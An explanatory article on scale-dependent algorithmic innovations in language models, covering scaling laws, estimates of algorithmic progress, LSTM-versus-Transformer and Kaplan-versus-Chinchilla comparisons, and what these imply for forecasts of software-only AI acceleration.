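# Scale-dependent algorithmic innovations and the case against software-only acceleration

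## What does it mean for an algorithmic gain to depend on scale?

Scale-dependent algorithmic innovations are changes to how developers train AI models that help more or less depending on how much computation the training uses. A new network design might save a small laboratory almost nothing but save a company with a million times the budget most of its training costs. How much of past AI progress came from such changes matters for the forecast that AI systems able to do AI research could speed up progress without any new chips.

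### Compute, loss and scaling laws

Researchers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. The largest runs of 2026 use around 10²⁶ FLOP. The controlled experiments behind much of the debate about scale dependence use at most about 10¹⁸, a hundred million times fewer.

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a large body of text. The standard measure of its error is the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 14%. Lower is better, but no model can reach zero because text is partly unpredictable. The lowest possible loss is the irreducible loss, written E, and training can remove only the loss above E.

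That removable part falls with compute in a regular way, which researchers call a scaling law:

L − E = A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C the training compute, and A a constant that sets the height of the curve. On a graph with logarithmic axes the law is a straight line, and the scaling exponent α is its steepness. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, fitted an exponent of 0.093 to small versions of a modern Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. At that exponent, ten times more compute cuts the reducible loss by only about 19%, and halving it takes roughly 1,700 times more compute. So a change in method that lowers the loss by a few per cent can have the same effect as a large increase in compute.

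### From a single number to a function

Software progress is any improvement in algorithms, training recipe or data that lowers the compute needed for a given capability. Researchers measure it by the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one. If the old method needs 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach some loss and the new one needs 10²⁰, the gain is 3×. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), an early study from OpenAI, found that by 2019 developers could match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with 44 times fewer operations, which meant that efficiency had doubled every 16 months.

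The 44× figure applies to one level of performance, and the gain may be different at another. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the gain as a function of compute, f(C). The new method needs C/f(C) FLOP to perform as well as the old method does with C FLOP. A single figure like 44× is the value of f at one C. An innovation is scale-invariant if f is about the same at every C, and scale-dependent if it is not.

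An invented example makes the difference concrete. Let the old method have a scaling exponent of 0.08. Give the new method the same exponent but a lower curve, so that it matches an old run of 10¹⁸ FLOP with half the compute. On logarithmic axes the two curves are parallel lines, the horizontal distance between them never changes, and the gain is 2× at any budget. Now keep the 2× gain at 10¹⁸ but give the new method an exponent of 0.10. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the gain yields

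f(C) = 2 × (C / 10¹⁸)^0.2

where 0.2 is 1 − 0.08/0.10. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 1.6.

| Compute of the old-method run (FLOP) | Gain with equal exponents | Gain with exponents 0.08 and 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 2× | 0.5× |
| 10¹⁶ | 2× | 0.8× |
| 10¹⁸ | 2× | 2× |
| 10¹⁹ | 2× | 3.2× |
| 10²¹ | 2× | 8× |
| 10²³ | 2× | 20× |
| 10²⁵ | 2× | 50× |

Below about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain in the right-hand column is less than 1, so the new method is worse than the old one. A team that compared the two at 10¹⁶ FLOP would find that the new method's reducible loss was about 2% higher and might well drop the idea, even though it lowers reducible loss by about 26% at 10²³ FLOP.

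When the curves are not parallel, the size of the gain also depends on the direction of the comparison. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, raised this in a blog post, *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024). One can ask how far to scale the old method up to match the new, or how far to scale the new one down to match the old. Both comparisons are valid and can give different figures, though people often treat them as the same quantity. In the invented example, the new method matches an old run of 10²³ FLOP with 20 times less compute, while the old method needs 42 times more compute to match a new run of 10²³ FLOP.

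The example also shows that measured progress can continue without any new discovery. Gundlach and colleagues cite a growth rate of 4.1× a year for the training compute of notable models. At that pace, the gain in the right-hand column rises by about a third every year, even with no new ideas after the first year. Measured against a baseline with the new exponent, the same models show no progress. Similarly, in their own fits, the measured gain of a series of modern models grows by about 63% a year against the LSTM, the older recurrent architecture that the Transformer displaced, but does not grow against an ordinary Transformer.

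Two straight lines may not describe real innovations. If the old method stops improving at some loss, no amount of compute lets it match a new method that reaches a lower one, and the gain has no finite value. Gains also depend on compute to varying degrees, as Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* stresses.

### How fast has software improved?

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress in language models assumes that gains do not depend on scale. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) gathered test results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on WikiText and Penn Treebank, two standard collections of text. They used a scaling law in which one part of the loss shrinks with the number of parameters N and another with the number of training tokens D, and training compute is roughly 6 × N × D. They then assumed that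 each year multiplies the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of data by constant factors, whatever the model's size. Their fit implied that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), which is close to a 3× gain a year.

Carried forward from 2014 to 2023, this trend gives a total gain of about 22,000×. Later papers often apply that figure to the full span of the data, 2012 to 2023. Ho and his co-authors never observed a gain that large between models in their dataset, and they warned that recent innovations might bring little or no benefit at much smaller scales. They also tested versions of their model in which the exponents change over time, as diverging curves would require. These predicted held-out results almost as well as the version they preferred, so their data cannot show whether newer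 methods shifted the curve or tilted it.

Later estimates mostly run higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into one capability score and estimates gains of about 6× a year, or about 9× counting only the models with the best algorithms at each date. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16× to 60× for models from 2023 to 2025, including gains from post-training, the further training that follows the main text-prediction phase. In Epoch AI's newsletter Gradient Updates, Ho collected the published figures and found error bars running from about 1.1× to 300× a year. His own best guess is 10×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, though he says the guess could easily change. A February 2026 essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, compares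 three estimates that agree more closely, with halving times of six to eight months, or about 3× to 4× a year.

The estimates differ partly because the studies measure different things. Ho and Besiroglu's team tracked the loss of models before post-training, while the MIRI post measured how little compute later developers needed to match an existing capability by any means. The estimates also depend on the chosen level of performance. Ho's 2024 blog post cites a computer-vision study in which moving the threshold changed the estimated halving time by a factor of ten. Data are also scarce, since companies often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks saturate within a year or two.

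Any estimate of software progress depends on how much capability compute alone adds, because whatever compute does not explain is counted as software progress. The benchmark study estimated the capability gained from extra compute within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each with a constant training recipe. The first two families gave estimates of software progress of 5× and 4× a year. In the third, extra compute seemed to add less capability, so more of the progress was attributed to software, and the estimate rose to 20×. The study has no good explanation for the difference. It also acknowledges that the yearly saving in compute might be larger at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, and that it assumed otherwise because it lacked the data to test this.

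Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, identified a deeper problem with the 2024 estimate. Its method assumes that software quality depends only on the date, so that all laboratories have equally good algorithms at any given time. In practice, algorithms differ between laboratories, and each laboratory decides how much data and compute to use after seeing how well its algorithms work, for instance in smaller experiments. If laboratories with better algorithms choose to use less data, the models trained on the most data will tend to have worse algorithms. The method then underestimates the benefit of extra data and overestimates software progress. The bias runs the other way if the laboratories with the best algorithms also use the most data.

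Whitfill does not claim to know whether the estimate is too high or too low, but one comparison suggests that it is too high. The exponent on data is about 0.37 in experiments that hold algorithms fixed, but about 0.04 in the 2024 fit. Calculating the rate of progress involves dividing by this exponent, so a first pass suggests that the fit overstates the exponential growth rate by a factor of about nine. If that factor held for the whole estimate, 3× a year would become about 1.1×. Whitfill says the exponents could differ for many reasons besides selection, and Ho and his co-authors attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset. Whitfill's simulations are firmer evidence that the bias can raise or lower the estimate. With a true rate of 45% a year, a correlation of −0.5 between data and hidden quality produced an estimate of 93%, and a correlation of +0.5 produced 16.5%.

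This evidence supports little more precision than "several times a year," and that rate comes from a period when compute was also growing several-fold a year.

### Software-only acceleration and the case against it

Forecasts about automated research use these estimates directly. Software-only acceleration is AI progress that speeds up because AI improves software while the stock of chips stays fixed. Its strong form is called a software intelligence explosion. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes the mechanism. Once AI systems can do all the work of AI research, a company could run orders of magnitude more of them than there are leading human researchers today. These systems find better software, which lets the same chips run more or better automated researchers, and those find further improvements.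 Diminishing returns counteract this, because researchers make the easy improvements first.

To judge which force is stronger, Forethought compared past growth in software efficiency, which it estimated had doubled about every six months, with growth in research effort over the same period. The ratio of the first to the second is called the returns to research effort. Software efficiency had probably grown faster, which in Forethought's model is enough for progress to accelerate. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of models could take months, but Forethought thinks workarounds for both obstacles are plausible.

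Scale dependence threatens the comparison itself. It credits research effort with all the measured software progress, although training runs were growing quickly in the same years. If part of the measured gain came from applying a few existing ideas at ever larger scale, researchers achieved less than the comparison supposes. Ho makes this objection in his Epoch AI essay and concludes that a software intelligence explosion is less likely than he had thought, though he does not rule it out. Spelled out in full, the case against software-only acceleration has four steps:

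1. Most past gains came from innovations that pay more at larger compute.
2. Such innovations look small, or even harmful, in small experiments.
3. Automated researchers limited to small experiments therefore miss them.
4. With the stock of chips fixed, software then improves too slowly to accelerate.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the algorithmic gain they can account for to two scale-dependent changes, chiefly the move from the LSTM to the Transformer. They write that such innovations "may appear modest at small scales" and that limits on compute growth "may substantially slow AI algorithmic progress".

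The second step does not follow from the first, although it is easy to read as a restatement. The difference between two exponents determines whether a gain grows with compute, but a small experiment can detect the gain only if the curves are already far enough apart at small compute. Suppose the gain in the invented example, with exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, were 20× at 10¹⁸ FLOP instead of 2×. It would grow with scale exactly as fast as before, but at 10¹⁵ FLOP it would still be 5×, which hardly any competent test would miss.

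The Transformer looks more like this second case, at least in the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, who measured an advantage of about eight times over the LSTM even at an easy loss target. But Ho and Besiroglu's team cites work in which older architectures were more efficient than the Transformer at small scale. In a discussion under the post *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, one participant remarks, from practical experience and without measurements, that techniques for large models often do worse than older methods when researchers scale them down. There may well be innovations whose benefits can't be detected at small scale, but evidence that most past gains grew with compute doesn't show that they were undetectable there.

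A disappointing result at one small scale need not be final either. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, observes that anyone who knew an innovation was scale-dependent would know to test it at many scales. Those scales need not be large. In the original example, a team limited to 10¹⁸ FLOP would measure gains of about 0.8×, 1.3× and 2× at 10¹⁶, 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, and would have good reason to suspect a steeper curve. Extrapolating from these results is risky, though, because a trend fitted across two orders of magnitude may not hold over the next eight.

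The argument's first step also supports its last without any claim about detection. When training compute stops growing, the gain from innovations that everyone already uses stops growing too. In the example, a field frozen at 10²³ FLOP would keep its 20× gain but get no more from that idea. Past rates of software progress would then overstate what the same research effort can deliver on fixed chips, even if automated researchers never overlooked anything. The size of the overstatement depends on how many new ideas remain that help at the compute already available. We can't learn this from history, because the field has never worked for long with its training compute frozen.

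The third step also assumes that a fixed stock of chips confines researchers to small experiments, but a company with enough chips for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP can test ideas at 10²⁴. However, automated researchers would generate far more ideas than it could test at that size.

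## How much of past progress in language models came from scale-dependent changes?

The main experimental evidence that past gains grew with compute comes from Gundlach and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in November 2025 and was published at ICML in 2026. They rebuilt older language-model recipes and trained them alongside a modern one. At small compute, they could account for less than 100× of the 22,000× gain that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated. They trace most of the rest to two changes whose gains grow with scale: the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, and a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between model size and the amount of training text. Their totals have changed considerably between versions of the paper.

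### What the changes are worth at small scale

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time. After each token it updates a fixed-size memory, using learned gates to control what it keeps, overwrites and passes on. Anything the model retains from the start of a passage has to survive every later update. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, replaces this running memory with attention, an operation that lets each position in the text draw directly on every earlier position. It can also process all the positions of a training passage at once.

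Later researchers refined the Transformer in many small ways. Gundlach and colleagues tested these refinements with ablations. They took a complete modern Transformer, replaced one component with its older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Their target loss, 5.3, is easy to reach. A model at that loss typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 0.5%, and a Transformer reaches it with roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP.

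Most components had little effect on compute needs. The choice of schedule for the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) changed them by less than 5%, and a simpler form of normalisation, the step that rescales signals inside the network, reduced them by 9%. Only a few changes reduced compute needs by a factor close to 2. Moving normalisation from after each attention step to before it reduced them by a factor of 1.87. The optimiser AdamW, which sets the step size for each weight separately, reduced them by a factor of 1.67 compared with plain stochastic gradient descent.

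The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7×, but Gundlach and colleagues measured a combined gain of 7.9×. A plausible reason is that several of these changes fix the same problem, such as unstable training, so a model that already has one benefits less from the next. Multiplying published gains therefore overestimates total progress, here by a factor of almost three. The combined figure also depends somewhat on method. It falls to 5.9× when the gap between the LSTM and the modern Transformer is measured from individual training curves instead of curves fitted to many runs.

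For changes that are hard to test in tiny models, Gundlach and colleagues took figures from other papers. They allowed up to 2× for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, about 3× for better datasets, and at most 1.7× for better tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Even with all of these multiplied in, the total is less than 100×, which leaves a factor of at least 220 unexplained.

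### Two curves with different slopes

Gundlach and colleagues then tested whether gains that change with scale could explain the missing factor. They trained three recipes at eight widths each: the modern Transformer, a "retro" Transformer with four components reverted to older forms, and an LSTM of the kind used before 2017. The Transformers had about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 million to 11 million, small enough to train on eight V100 GPUs in about three days. For each recipe, they kept the best loss L at each level of compute C, subtracted an irreducible loss E of 1.9, and fitted the scaling law L − E = A × C^(−α) to the points from 10¹⁶ FLOP upward.

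| Recipe | Height of the curve, A | Scaling exponent, α | Cut in reducible loss from 10× compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 | 19.3% |
| Retro Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 | 18.5% |
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 | 14.3% |

Gundlach and colleagues treat the refinements made after 2017 as scale-invariant because the two Transformer curves are nearly parallel. But they scaled most of these refinements only as a bundle, so a component that helps more at larger scale could in principle be offset by one that helps less. The exponents also differ slightly, and if that difference is real, the modern recipe's advantage over the retro one grows from about 1.1× at 10¹⁶ FLOP to about 2× at 10²².

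The LSTM's curve is clearly flatter, so the Transformer's advantage grows as loss falls. This is the study's firmest finding because part of the growth occurred within the range of the experiments. In the first version of the paper, the advantage was 6.28× at a loss of 5.3 and 26× at a loss of 4.4. The latest fits imply almost the same increase, from about 7× to 25×.

The gain at larger budgets follows from the two fitted curves. Suppose a Transformer trains with C_T FLOP. An LSTM reaches the same loss with C_L FLOP when

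39.7 × C_L^(−0.067) = 86.2 × C_T^(−0.093)

The irreducible loss drops out because both curves share it. Solving for C_L and dividing by C_T gives the gain:

C_L / C_T = (39.7 / 86.2)^(1/0.067) × C_T^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ 9.4 × 10⁻⁶ × C_T^0.388

At 10¹⁶ FLOP this comes to about 15×, and at 10²² to about 3,200×. One can equally start from the LSTM's budget and ask how little compute a Transformer needs to match it. Solving the same equation for C_T gives

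C_L / C_T ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ × C_L^0.280

which is about 7× at 10¹⁶ FLOP and 340× at 10²².

| Budget (FLOP) | Gain if this is the Transformer's budget | Gain if this is the LSTM's budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 15× | 7× |
| 10¹⁸ | 91× | 26× |
| 10²⁰ | 540× | 93× |
| 10²² | 3,200× | 340× |
| 10²⁵ | 47,000× | 2,300× |

Both columns describe the same pair of curves. An LSTM would need about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match a Transformer trained with 10²² FLOP, while a Transformer would need about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to match an LSTM trained with 10²² FLOP. Saying that "the Transformer was worth 3,000× by 2023" therefore means little without specifying which model's budget is fixed. The figures that fix the LSTM's budget also involve less guesswork, because the 3,200× gain at a fixed Transformer budget requires extending the LSTM's curve more than seven orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. Changing the LSTM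 exponent from 0.067 to 0.0666, which rounds to the same value, would raise that gain to about 4,600×.

### From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's

The other large scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between model size and training data, not in the network itself. Training compute (C) is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to trade one against the other. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. Under their rule, as Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct it, parameters grow as C^0.73 and data only as C^0.27. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that parameters and data should grow at about the same pace.

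To measure what the correction was worth, Gundlach and colleagues took the loss formula from the Chinchilla work as the truth:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

They then compared the loss from each rule at the same compute. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023, a model built by Kaplan's rule would have about 50 billion parameters and train on 43 billion tokens. Under the Chinchilla split, it would have about 6 billion parameters and train on 370 billion tokens. The Chinchilla split lowers the reducible loss from about 0.53 to 0.43, and a developer following Kaplan's rule would need 3.7 times more compute to reach the lower loss.

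This gain falls and then rises with compute, so it does not follow a power law. The formula of Gundlach and colleagues gives about 2.6× at 10¹⁶ FLOP, almost 1× at 10¹⁹, and about 18× at 10²⁴. Kaplan's rule was close to optimal around 10¹⁹ FLOP, so switching from it brought almost no benefit there. The two rules differ more at smaller and larger amounts of compute.

The 3.7× figure is also less certain than its derivation suggests, because it relies on a different loss curve from the rest of the study. The Chinchilla formula implies a scaling exponent of about 0.154, while the team's own Transformers have an exponent of 0.093. On that flatter curve, the same 18% cut in reducible loss would correspond to about 8.6×.

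Kaplan's error came from small models. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, showed this with simulated data. They used the Chinchilla formula to generate training curves for 20 models with 790 to 1.58 billion parameters, about the range Kaplan's team had used. Like Kaplan's team, they left the embedding parameters (the table that turns tokens into vectors) out of the model size. They then fitted a power law to the most efficient runs and got an exponent close to Kaplan's 0.73, although all the data came from Chinchilla's formula. Embeddings make up a much larger share of very small models than of large ones, so leaving them out distorts the trend at small sizes.

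Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reached a similar diagnosis with real training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They copied Kaplan's main experimental settings and got an exponent close to 0.88, the value they take from a different fit in Kaplan's paper. Counting the arithmetic in the model's last layer, which Kaplan had left out, lowered the exponent to 0.699. Kaplan's team had also used a fixed warm-up, the period when the learning rate gradually rises, of about 1.6 billion tokens, which takes up much of a short run but little of a long one. Correcting this as well lowered the exponent to 0.603, more than halfway from 0.88 to 0.5, the value at which added compute is split evenly between parameters and data.

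Researchers took two years to notice the mistake. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* offers two likely reasons: the mistake cost little until training runs became very large, and finding it required a series of expensive runs. Small experiments misled researchers here by producing a scaling rule that looked reliable and became costly only at larger budgets. The case against software-only acceleration describes a different problem, in which small experiments hide a good idea.

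### The total for 2012 to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues account for a gain of 3,360× by 2023, 88% of it scale-dependent. The percentage is a share of the gain's logarithm, because the individual gains multiply. The scale-dependent part is therefore about 1,270×, which leaves about 2.6× for scale-invariant changes. Dividing 1,270× by the 3.7× gain from rebalancing leaves roughly 340× for the move from the LSTM to a Transformer that still follows Kaplan's rule.

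The 88% figure counts the Transformer's entire gain as scale-dependent, including the part already available at small scale. The Transformer was several times more efficient than the LSTM even at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The figure therefore does not mean that 88% of progress would have been lost if training runs had stayed small.

Earlier versions gave larger totals. The ICML abstract by Gundlach and colleagues still gives 6,930× by 2023, with close to 90% of the logarithmic gain scale-dependent. The first version also gave 21,400× for 2025. MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the study, highlighted the 2025 result in its summary, with 91% of the gain scale-dependent at 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The 2025 figure is larger mainly because two more years of growth in compute enlarge the same two gains. The drop from 6,930× to 3,360× comes from new fits to the small-scale data, since the end year is the same. The share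 is more robust than the total, because the revision halved the total but barely changed the share.

### Progress relative to what?

The growth rates of 63% a year against LSTMs and 0% against ordinary Transformers both come from one series of modern mixture-of-experts models, each trained with more compute than the one before. The 0% depends on the assumption that these models have the same 2× advantage at every scale over dense Transformers, which use the whole network for every token.

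The published 63% annual growth in the Transformer's gain comes entirely from growth in compute. In the fitted curves, the gain rises as the compute budget to the power 0.280 or 0.388, depending on which model's budget is fixed. If compute grows 4.1× a year, the gain grows by about 48% or 73% a year, which are on either side of 63%. For a forecast, the best method available today is a more useful baseline, and past growth doesn't guarantee gains over it.

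### How well does the result hold up?

The extrapolation is the weakest part of the estimate. The experiments end at around 10¹⁸ FLOP and the 2023 total applies to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, about four orders of magnitude further, so small changes in slope produce large changes in gain. If the LSTM's curve passed through the same point at 10¹⁷ FLOP but had an exponent of 0.077 instead of 0.067, the Transformer's gain at an LSTM budget of 10²² FLOP would fall from about 340× to about 100×. In their sensitivity analysis, Gundlach and colleagues find totals from 485× to 35,860×, or from 17× to 2.16 million× when they allow more variation. The claim that the gain is in the hundreds or more holds across the narrower range, but the wider range is compatible with almost any view of the last decade.

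The irreducible loss is one source of this uncertainty. Gundlach and colleagues set it at 1.9, and other studies of similar text have found values from about 1.7 to 2.0. The models' losses in the experiments are above 4, so the choice barely affects how well the curves fit. It matters much more at 10²² FLOP, where the fits predict a loss of about 2.7 for the Transformer and 3.2 for the LSTM.

Porian and colleagues found exponents from 0.092 to 0.106 in much larger runs, which gives some outside support for the Transformer's exponent of 0.093. There is little comparable evidence for the LSTM's exponent, and the gap in slopes depends on both.

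Better tuning could also shrink the gap. Gundlach and colleagues put the same effort into choosing learning rates for every recipe, testing at least four model sizes and interpolating between them. But researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have published little about scaling LSTMs. The study's LSTM has a single layer at every size, and its settings mostly come from a 2017 paper on models of about 10 million parameters. One of those settings is dropout, which disables random parts of the network during training. Removing it lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9, a large change given that the study's whole comparison falls between about 4 and 6. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the slope.

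Two details of the set-up may have biased the comparison in opposite directions. The LSTM learned from stretches of only 32 tokens at a time, which makes longer connections in the text harder to learn and may have hurt its performance. But all the models trained on passages of 128 tokens, which may have held back the Transformer. Ho and colleagues note that Transformers may be better suited to long contexts, so a test on passages of more than 1,000 tokens could show a larger advantage for them.

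Recurrent networks as a class may not have flatter curves. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that xLSTMs, a 2024 redesign of the LSTM, reach a lower training loss than Transformers for the same compute, and that their advantage grows with context length. Gundlach and colleagues deliberately left out the xLSTM because they wanted a baseline from before the Transformer. Their 0.067 therefore describes one older design with one set of settings, and does not necessarily apply to every network that reads text one token at a time. It is still a fair baseline for measuring past progress, because people used that older design.

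The closest thing to an independent check on the Transformer's gain is a much smaller figure from Ho and colleagues. From their historical dataset of 103 Transformers and 127 other models, they estimated that the Transformer lowers reducible loss by about 4.6%. This is equivalent to a 7.2× increase in compute at 10²⁵ FLOP (95% confidence interval 3.3× to 45.7×) and 6.6× at 10²². Even the LSTM-budget figure of 340× is far above that confidence interval.

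The two estimates conflict less than they seem to. Ho and colleagues assumed that the Transformer cuts reducible loss by the same proportion at every scale, so their method could not have detected a difference in slope. They also did not control for context length. Still, nobody has observed a gain in the hundreds at 10²² FLOP, because nobody has reported training an LSTM with that much compute.

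Gundlach and colleagues cite two further estimates in support. They credit the first, a gain of about 60×, to Ho and colleagues, but it comes from Hernandez and Brown's 2020 study, which found that a Transformer needed 61 times less compute than a 2014 network to reach the same quality on an English-to-French translation test. The second, from Sanderson and colleagues, is 20× to 50× at around 10¹⁹ FLOP. The latest fits give about 49× at an LSTM budget of that size, so the curves look reasonable a little beyond the experiments, but they have not been checked at the scales that produce most of the claimed gain.

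The comparison with 22,000× is also loose, because that figure covers nine years and Gundlach and colleagues compared it with gains since 2012. Over eleven years, a halving every eight months gives about 90,000×, so the unexplained part would be closer to 30× than to 7×. However, the eight-month halving time may overstate the speed of progress, as Whitfill's first-pass comparison of exponents suggested.

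A different assumption about compute could close the gap or overshoot it. The figure of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP for 2023 comes from a trend through notable models, and the largest models used far more. In early 2024, Ho and colleagues took 10²⁵ FLOP as the budget of a frontier model. Using their figure multiplies the Transformer's gain by about 6 when measured at the LSTM's budget and about 13 at the Transformer's, and raises the total from 3,360× to more than 20,000×. That would be close to Ho and colleagues' number, but only because of a different choice of which models count as the frontier.

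We should not expect the ablations to account for all of the measured progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that they leave out the changes that made long contexts practical, which should explain some of it. Counting FLOP also misses other kinds of improvement. According to Gundlach and colleagues, several of the components that saved little compute in the ablations made training more stable, and some engineering advances made very large runs possible. A small experiment that measures only FLOP would record almost no benefit from either kind of improvement.

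### With training compute held fixed

The case against software-only acceleration depends on how fast algorithms would have improved if training runs had not grown. Forethought estimated this in August 2026 from the first version of the paper. With compute growing as it did, that version implies a gain of 21,400× from 2017 to 2025, a doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP throughout, it implies a gain of 155×, a doubling about every 13 months, so by this measure progress at fixed compute was about half as fast.

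The later revisions leave the ratio roughly unchanged. With the latest fits, the Transformer's gain measured on the LSTM's budget is 26× at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 340× at 10²². Measured on the Transformer's budget, the gains are 91× and 3,200×. In both cases, the logarithm of the smaller gain is about 56% of the logarithm of the larger one. The choice of 10¹⁸ FLOP matters more than the revisions, because a field held at 10¹⁶ would have gained less and one held at 10²⁰ would have gained more.

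Gundlach and colleagues also give a much lower figure for progress at 10¹⁸ FLOP, about 20×. They compare this with the 32× that Moore's law, the doubling of chip performance about every two years, would produce in a decade. If the 20× figure is right, developers of small models have gained more from better chips than from better algorithms.

Forethought notes that even the 13-month doubling time would be vastly longer without the Transformer. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, changes to the core learning algorithm have probably improved efficiency by less than 10× since 2018. That is about 30% a year, or a doubling roughly every two and a half years. The estimate comes from a self-described non-expert's reading of the literature and excludes gains from better data and post-training.

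The historical rate of progress at fixed compute ranges from a doubling every 13 months to one every few years, depending on whether the period includes a change as large as the Transformer. With only one such change on record, or two counting the Chinchilla correction, there is little basis for estimating how often another will come. In a LessWrong discussion of *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, one reader expected software progress to fizzle out once compute stopped growing, because no other improvement had been large. Another replied that if two changes brought 91% of the gains, nobody can know what a third would do.

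## Which other innovations gain or lose with scale?

All of the scale-dependent gain that Gundlach and colleagues found came from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, but they tested most other changes at only one size or as a bundle. Other groups have measured individual changes at several sizes and, apart from the switch away from LSTMs, mostly found gains that stay about the same or shrink as models grow. There are few clear cases of a method that performs worse than the alternative at small scale and better at larger scale.

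### Five changes at two model sizes

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) sorted well-known innovations into compute-independent (scale-invariant) and compute-dependent changes. Compute-dependent changes help little or do harm at low compute but bring large benefits at high compute. Relying mainly on published results, the researchers classed the Transformer, mixture-of-experts models and two more efficient forms of attention as compute-dependent.

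Standard attention runs in several parallel "heads", each with its own stored vectors, called keys and values. In sparse attention, each token skips most earlier tokens. In multi-query attention, all heads share one set of keys and values.

They classed rotary embeddings, FlashAttention and layer normalisation as compute-independent. Rotary embeddings encode word order by rotating the vectors that attention compares, and FlashAttention reorders attention's arithmetic so that the chip moves less data.

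The team then tested five of these seven changes. They left out the Transformer and mixture-of-experts, which they credit with the largest gains. They trained nanoGPT, a small public version of OpenAI's GPT-2, at about 50 million and about 110 million parameters. Every run lasted 50,000 steps, although a full-size nanoGPT needs about 600,000 to converge. They measured a variant's gain by dividing 50,000 by the number of steps it needed to match the plain model's final loss. If a variant never matched it, they compared how quickly the two models reached the variant's best loss.

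| Change | Gain at 50M parameters | Gain at 110M parameters | Lowest loss at 50M | Lowest loss at 110M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain model) | 1.00× | 1.00× | 3.799 | 3.542 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× | 3.846 | 3.535 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× | 3.886 | 3.418 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06× | 1.00× | 3.794 | 3.532 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× | 3.725 | 3.498 |
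| Rotary embeddings | 1.87× | 1.35× | 3.725 | 3.398 |
| Last three combined | 3.48× | 1.80× | 3.656 | 3.287 |

The abstract highlights a combined gain of 3.5×, but this is for the smaller model, and the larger one gains only 1.8×. The combined gain therefore also depends on scale, but in the opposite direction, halving when the model roughly doubles in size. Part of the drop may come from the set-up, because the two models are at different stages of training after 50,000 steps. Sanderson and colleagues also suggest that the three changes reinforce each other, but multiplying the separate gains gives 3.65× and 1.92×, slightly more than the combined figures.

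The results don't establish that the two attention variants are "compute-dependent." By the team's definition, a compute-dependent change brings large benefits at high compute, and these two had only stopped doing harm. Their gains might keep rising with scale or level off at 1×. Both variants remove something that a small model may need but a larger one, with capacity to spare, may not. In that case the penalty would fade with size and no gain would follow. Two model sizes that differ by a factor of 2.2 are not enough to tell which will happen.

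The published numbers are also inconsistent. At the larger size, both variants reached a lower loss than the plain model, so they must have matched its final loss within 50,000 steps, and their gains should be at least 1×. If the losses are right, sparse attention went from clearly worse than the plain model to clearly better, a real crossover, but if the gains are right, it never overtook the plain model.

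Henry Josephson, a co-author, used a different definition when he described the work for Epoch AI. He called a change compute-independent if its benefits appear at small scale and "continue or accelerate" with more compute. The Transformer might meet this definition, since Gundlach and colleagues measured its advantage in tiny models.

Josephson also estimated that compute-dependent changes account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. As a share of the gain's logarithm, the paper's estimates give 86% to 89%, close to the 88% that Gundlach and colleagues found. But this share includes large gains for mixture-of-experts and sparse attention that are based on a few published comparisons.

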